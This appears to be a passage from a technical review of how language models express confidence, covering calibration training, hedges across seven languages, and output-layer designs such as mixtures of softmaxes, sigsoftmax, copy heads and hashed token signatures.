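They also trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning became unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If the model has a chance q of being right, its expected reward is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it, so the marker raises the expected reward when q is below 4/7, or about 57%. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this gain may come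 from formatting, because the grading used the final answer line, which the original model completed in only 59% of its responses.

Cacioli's preregistered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B shows how such training can fail. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid teaching it false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. On new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

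Cacioli then restored the missing questions, a change that was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 for token entropy. A control model, trained on the same targets in random order, stayed at 0.501. However, the trained model stated almost nothing but 5% or 95%:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

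These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would remove nearly all of this error and leave the AUROC unchanged. The two extremes reflect the training targets, because on 85% of the questions the model had been right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points, perhaps because the model learned its own wrong answers from the restored questions.

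Training can make a model's stated confidence competitive with a probe's. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence on mathematics problems. After recalibration, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125 on competition problems, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure they tried.

### Hedges in seven languages

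People more often express doubt with phrases such as "I think" or "it's likely" than with percentages. Comparing the two requires knowing what readers take the phrases to mean. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 560 hedged answers written by GPT-5 mini in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Up to ten native speakers of each language gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer might express. The average range was 23 points wide in English and 29 in Hindi.

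Readers' interpretations of hedges also varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than most other speakers did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest ones. A model that translated its hedges literally could therefore be well calibrated for readers of one language but not another.

Terranova and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the ranges for each phrase and used these distributions to score hedges from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, then hedges, then stated percentages. The models favoured multiples of 5 when stating percentages, and some gave less than 25% for their chosen answer to a question with four options, although a random guess would have a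 25% chance of being right.

Token probabilities lose this advantage when the question has no answer options. In a smaller test with free-form answers, calibration was poor for both the average token probability (ECE 0.537) and hedges (ECE 0.490). Token probabilities in free text depend on wording as well as confidence in the answer.

Instruction tuning made the letter probabilities and the sampled answers less calibrated, in line with the results in the previous section. But it made hedges and stated percentages better calibrated, which Terranova and colleagues attribute to the models becoming better at following instructions and keeping to a format.

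The prompt also affects calibration. When Terranova and colleagues asked for a hedge along with the answer, the letter probabilities had an average ECE of 0.28, compared with 0.11 for a plain prompt. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single wording to ask for confidence, which assumes that other wordings would give the same result.

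English was better calibrated than every other language in the study, although its lead over French was not statistically significant. The gap is wider for languages with less training text. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 and token probability had an ECE of 0.429, while in English the two were about equal. The prompts for the two measures led to the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions, but stated confidence was still worse calibrated on those questions. A model uses the same output matrix in every language, so limited width alone would not explain why stating confidence as a number worsens calibration so much more in African languages than in English.

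## Redesigned output layers: mixtures, non-linearities and copying

Several designs replace or extend the single output matrix and softmax at the end of a language model. Most aim to raise the rank of the log-probabilities, and one of the newest also gives the earlier layers a second source of training signal. Their papers mostly report perplexity or benchmark accuracy, so readers have to infer the effect on calibration from how each design works.

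### Averaging distributions instead of hidden vectors

The mixture of softmaxes, which Yang and colleagues introduced together with the rank theorem, computes several distributions and averages them:

1. The network's last layer produces a vector g.
2. K small layers turn g into K different hidden vectors.
3. The output matrix W and softmax turn each hidden vector into a full distribution. All K distributions use the same W.
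4. Another small layer computes K weights from g, which add up to 1.
5. The prediction is the weighted average of the K distributions.

At the T-junction, "left" and "right" should each get half the probability, and the output embeddings are −1 for "left", 0 for "straight" and 1 for "right". Two components are enough here, for example one with h = 5 and one with h = −5, each with a weight of ½.

| | left | straight | right |
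|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with h = 5 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Softmax with h = −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Average of the two distributions | 0.497 | 0.007 | 0.497 |
| Softmax of the average h, which is 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The averaged distribution is 0.007 nats from the true distribution, compared with 0.405 for the best single softmax, and longer hidden vectors would bring it closer. In the jester example, one component likewise favours "king" and the other "woman", while "queen" and "man" stay unlikely in both.

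Averaging the hidden vectors first doesn't help, because the logits are then still W times a single vector of d numbers, and the rank theorem applies as before. With averaged distributions, the log-probability of token i is

ln Σₖ πₖ exp(wᵢ · hₖ) / Zₖ,

where πₖ is the weight of component k and Zₖ its softmax denominator. The logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate dot products, so the log-probabilities no longer have to lie in a space of d + 1 dimensions.

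A mixture can divide probability between tokens that are far apart, but it can't raise a token above the highest probability that a single softmax could give it. At the crossroads, "straight" should get 2/3, but with these embeddings no component can give it more than 1/3, so the average of the components can't exceed 1/3 either.

### The results from 2018

On Penn Treebank, the mixture reached a test perplexity of 54.44 with 22 million parameters. The best comparable model with an ordinary softmax reached 57.3 with 24 million. On a much larger dataset with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the mixture lowered perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10, a drop of 0.14 nats in cross-entropy.

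Yang and colleagues also trained a control model that averages the hidden vectors and has the same number of parameters as the mixture. Before a final round of fine-tuning, the Penn Treebank perplexities were 58.95 for the ordinary model, 57.55 for the control and 55.97 for the mixture. The control does not increase the rank, yet it achieved about half of the mixture's improvement over the ordinary model. On WikiText-2 the control did slightly worse than the ordinary model (65.98 against 65.40), while the mixture reached 63.33.

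The mixture's predictions also varied more with context. The average KL divergence between random pairs of contexts was 5.28, compared with 4.76 for the ordinary model. In one test sentence, after a passage about Poland and the Soviet Union, the word to predict after "as the days go by the south" was "african". The mixture's top guesses included "africa", "african", "korea" and "korean", while the control gave a 38% probability to the sentence ending there and 8% to "and".

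The mixture that produced these gains was slower to train. With equal batch sizes, training took 1.9 to 3.8 times as long at the numbers of softmaxes that Yang and colleagues used for their main results. In one setting, the mixture fitted on a single processor only if its batches were split, and training took 6.4 times as long. Mixtape, a 2019 design by some of the same researchers, was designed to provide the same benefit with less computation.

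The 2018 models were recurrent networks. For transformers, the clearest gain from a mixture is in Chang and McCallum's GPT-2 test on capitals and countries, described in the section on shared probability.

### Bending the logits

Passing each logit through a non-linear function raises the rank with less computation. The rank limit exists because the logarithm of softmax's exponential is the logit itself. Kanai and colleagues' sigsoftmax replaces the exponential e^z with e^z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Apart from the normalising constant, the logarithm is then 2z − ln(1 + e^z), which is not linear in z.

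Suppose d = 1 and three tokens have output embeddings 1, 2 and 0. Under softmax, the gap in log-probability between the second and third tokens is always twice the gap between the first and third, whatever the hidden state h is. Under sigsoftmax, the ratio of these gaps is 1.86 when h = 1 and 2.12 when h = −1, so the log-probabilities are no longer confined to the two-dimensional space that softmax allows. Sigsoftmax adds no parameters, and in the experiments it had lower perplexity than softmax on both Penn Treebank and WikiText-2.

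Kanai and colleagues tried other functions too. They measured these results on Penn Treebank, with models that kept adjusting to the test text as they read it:

| Output function | Rank of log-probabilities | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid alone | 1,304 | 48.9 |
| Sigsoftmax | 4,640 | 49.2 |
| ReLU | 8,243 | about 278,000 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,980 | 48.0 |
| Mixture of sigsoftmaxes | 9,986 | 47.7 |

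The ordinary softmax had rank 402, as expected for a model with d = 400 and a bias term. High rank doesn't guarantee good predictions. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, produced a rank of 8,243 but a perplexity far worse than the 10,000 that uniform guessing would give. Kanai and colleagues attribute the poor perplexity to numerical instability. The sigmoid did slightly better than sigsoftmax with less than a third of the rank, although it did worse on WikiText-2.

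Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, let the model learn the function applied to each logit before the softmax. The function must be increasing, so that it preserves the ranking of the tokens. Ordinary softmax and sigsoftmax are special cases. On standard benchmarks, models with the learned function had lower perplexity than models with either of these and were comparable to the mixture of softmaxes, with little extra time or memory.

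Their paper also helps explain why rank is a poor guide to quality. Fitting a matrix of log-probabilities by least squares puts most weight on unlikely tokens, because a tiny change in a small probability is a large change in its logarithm. Rank is also very sensitive to non-linear functions. Squaring every entry of a rank-400 matrix can raise its rank to as much as 80,200, eight times the size of the Penn Treebank vocabulary.

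Sigsoftmax and the learned functions are increasing, so they change how far apart the probabilities are but not which rankings are possible. They therefore can't solve the problems in the section on shared probability, however high they raise the rank. At the T-junction, the logits for "left", "straight" and "right" are −h, 0 and h. Any increasing function leaves "straight" between the other two, so "left" and "right" can't both outrank it. For the same reason, "king" and "woman" can't both outrank "queen" and "man" if their embeddings form an exact parallelogram.

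### An objection about gradients

Godey and Artzi object that all these designs leave the gradient bottleneck in place. An ordinary layer, a mixture and sigsoftmax all compute V log-probabilities from one vector. If that vector has d numbers, a small change in it can move the log-probabilities in at most d independent directions, because the Jacobian has V rows and d columns and therefore rank at most d. The gradient passes back through this matrix during training, so the earlier layers receive only d numbers for each position. In a mixture with 15 components, for example, all 15 hidden vectors are computed from the same vector g, and their gradients combine into a single gradient for g.

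This objection is correct, but it concerns only the number of directions. In an ordinary layer, W fixes these directions for every context, whereas in a non-linear layer they change with the context. A type of error that can't pass back through the layer in one context may therefore do so in another. Godey and Artzi accept that some functions might lose less of the signal than others. Their measurements cover ordinary output matrices, so it isn't known how much a mixture loses.

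### A second head that copies

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi add a second output head that predicts the next token by pointing at earlier positions in the text. Copying is often possible because about 60% of the tokens in their training text already occur in the preceding 4,000 tokens.

The copy head works like attention. It turns the current hidden vector into a query and the hidden vector at every position so far into a key. A softmax over the dot products of the query and the keys gives each position a weight. The head then adds the weights of positions that hold the same token, which gives a distribution over the tokens already in the text.

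Two further numbers determine how much the copy head counts. The ordinary head has one extra entry in its vocabulary, a copy token that never appears in text, and its probability c is the gate. The copy head has one extra key, the sink, which lets it pass the decision back when the text contains nothing suitable. If the sink gets weight s, the copy head's share is λ = c(1 − s), and the prediction is

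p = (1 − λ) · p_ordinary + λ · p_copy.

Suppose the text so far is "Dr. Okafor greeted the patient, who thanked Dr.", and the name is one token. If the ordinary head gives "Okafor" a probability of 2%, the copy head gives it 90%, c is 0.6 and s is 0.1, then λ is 0.54. The combined probability of "Okafor" is 0.46 × 0.02 + 0.54 × 0.90, or about 50%.

This design also handles the jester's sentence. "King" and "woman" both occur earlier in it, so the copy head can split its weight equally between them. "Queen" and "man" do not, so the copy head gives them no weight, whatever their output embeddings are.

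The objection about gradients applies only partly to the copy head. Its prediction depends on the current hidden vector and, through the keys, on those at all earlier positions. Its error signal covers only the positions so far, usually a few thousand at most, instead of the whole vocabulary. In models with 135 million parameters, the ordinary head lost more than 99% of its gradient norm, while the copy head kept up to 85% at early positions. A token that hasn't yet appeared in the text still depends entirely on the ordinary head.

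### How much copying helps

Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, with and without the copy head. They used three types of attention: full attention, where every layer can attend to the whole text; sliding-window attention, where each layer can attend only to the last 256 tokens; and a hybrid that alternates between the two. The table gives results for the largest models. The speed-up is how much sooner the model with the copy head reached the ordinary model's final loss, and the last column is the average score on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests after fine-tuning.

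| Attention | Perplexity on web text | Speed-up | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.17 → 9.06 | 1.25 times | 24.2 → 26.4 |
| Hybrid | 9.20 → 9.06 | 1.25 times | 24.3 → 25.5 |
| Sliding window | 9.65 → 9.24 | 2 times | 18.9 → 24.0 |

The perplexity gains on web text were 0.01 to 0.04 nats. On documents from PDF files, which differ from the training text, perplexity fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The sliding-window model gained most, partly because the copy head also gave it access to text outside its window. Full and hybrid models already had that access, so this doesn't explain their gains.

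The copy head adds only 0.5% more parameters to the 1.7-billion model and slows its training by about 3%. In speed tests on untrained models with 9 and 30 billion parameters, training speed differed by no more than 1%. Generating text took 1 to 4% longer per token.

Godey and Artzi attribute most of the improvement to the extra gradient path. When they trained with the copy head's gradient blocked from reaching the earlier layers, the gain in a 135-million-parameter model shrank from 0.031 to 0.008 nats. Models that predict bytes have no bottleneck, since V is 257 and d is 576, and the copy head brought them no gain. The full models also improved on tokens where the copy probability was close to zero, which suggests that the layers shared by both heads had learned more.

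None of these tests fully separates the gradient bottleneck from the usefulness of copying. Blocking the gradient also prevents the earlier layers from learning queries and keys that suit the copy head, so copying would work less well even if the ordinary head lost no signal. The byte models remove the limit on expressible distributions along with the gradient bottleneck. On SpamLang, the artificial language of repeated symbols, models with the copy head succeeded at every vocabulary size up to about 512,000, while the ordinary model reached 34% accuracy at that size. But SpamLang consists entirely of copying, so the copy head can express the solution directly.

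A comparison with older designs is more informative about expressiveness. In 2023, Chang and co-workers proposed using a separate projection of the hidden vector to score tokens already in the text. The scores of these tokens are then no longer constrained by those of other vocabulary tokens whose embeddings form a parallelogram with theirs. When Godey and Artzi trained 135-million-parameter models with this change alone, perplexity fell only from 16.34 to 16.25, whereas their own design reached 15.85. Two older copying designs reached 15.88 and 15.94, so copying matters much more than the details of the gate.

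### Predicting a token in four parts

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces each token's own row in the output matrix with a signature of several numbers, such as 12, 40 and 56 for "cat". Hash functions assign these numbers more or less at random. Tokens may share some numbers but never a whole signature. The main version uses four numbers, each between 0 and 16,383, for a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.

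At the output, the model predicts a distribution over the first number and uses it to update its hidden vector, then does the same for the second, third and fourth. A token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its four numbers. Nearly all possible signatures belong to no token, so when the model generates text, it rescales the probabilities of real tokens so that they add up to 1.

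Xue and colleagues calculate that the rank limit rises from d to as much as 4d, because four vectors contribute to each log-probability. At 1 billion parameters, accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 30.4% to 35.3%, and a version shrunk to match the ordinary model's parameter count did equally well. At 3 billion, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 37.3%. But the ordinary model did worse at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion, so the larger gap may partly reflect a weak baseline. At 100 million parameters, the results were mixed. Each result comes from a single training run.

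The formulas imply a calibration problem. The update after each number uses an average over all its possible values, not the value that belongs to a particular token, so the four distributions are independent of one another given the context. Suppose one token should get 80% and another 20%, and their signatures share no numbers. The training loss is lowest when each of the four distributions is split 80/20. Multiplying the probabilities gives the first token 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 and the second 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. Mixed signatures almost certainly belong to no token, so after rescaling the first token gets 99.6% instead of 80%.

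In general, the rescaled distribution is close to the true one raised to the fourth power, which is what a temperature of ¼ would produce. Equal splits are unaffected, and a temperature of 4 would undo the distortion. The distortion would have little effect on the benchmark scores, because they depend mainly on which answer the model rates most likely. But a model trained this way should be very overconfident whenever the plausible tokens aren't equally likely, unless its developers correct for it.

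### Comparing the designs

| Design | Limit it addresses | Extra cost | Largest model | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of softmaxes | Rank, separate peaks | 1.9 to 3.8 times the training time | 113 million parameters | Perplexity |
| Sigsoftmax | Rank | No extra parameters | Three-layer recurrent network | Perplexity |
| Learned increasing function | Rank | Little time or memory | Recurrent networks | Perplexity, matching of the top token |
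| Copy head | Rank and gradients, for tokens already in the text | About 3% of training speed | 1.7 billion | Perplexity, benchmark scores |
| Hash signatures | Rank, parameters per token | Twice the embedding parameters in the main version | 3 billion | Benchmark scores |

None of the reported results measures calibration. Perplexity can't substitute for a calibration measure, because it combines calibration error with grouping loss, and a better output layer may reduce one while increasing the other.

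In the junction example, suppose T-junctions and crossroads are equally common. A single softmax with one hidden number gives each direction a probability of 1/3 at every junction and is strongly calibrated. A mixture of two softmaxes with the same embeddings can match the T-junctions as closely as we like, but at crossroads its best prediction is still 1/3 for each direction.

| Output layer | Perplexity | Calibration error | Grouping loss |
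|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 3.00 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Mixture of two | 2.45 | 0.116 | 0 |

The mixture is never further from the truth than the layer it replaces and is much closer at T-junctions, but it is no longer calibrated. It now predicts 1/3 only at crossroads, where people go straight on two thirds of the time. If all the junctions were T-junctions, the same change of output layer would instead remove a calibration error of 0.405. Real mixtures made predictions vary more with context, which suggests that at least some of their gain came from lower grouping loss.

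Redesigned output layers probably improve answers only slightly, judging by Chang and McCallum's results on questions with many acceptable answers, and they improve stated confidence even less.

The copy head could affect calibration most in repetitive text, where it makes repeated tokens much easier to predict. GPT-2 Small has a neuron that lowers the model's confidence on such text, and a model that copies more readily might need its confidence lowered further. Godey and Artzi have published their models, including pairs that differ only in the copy head, so other researchers could compare calibration within each pair.
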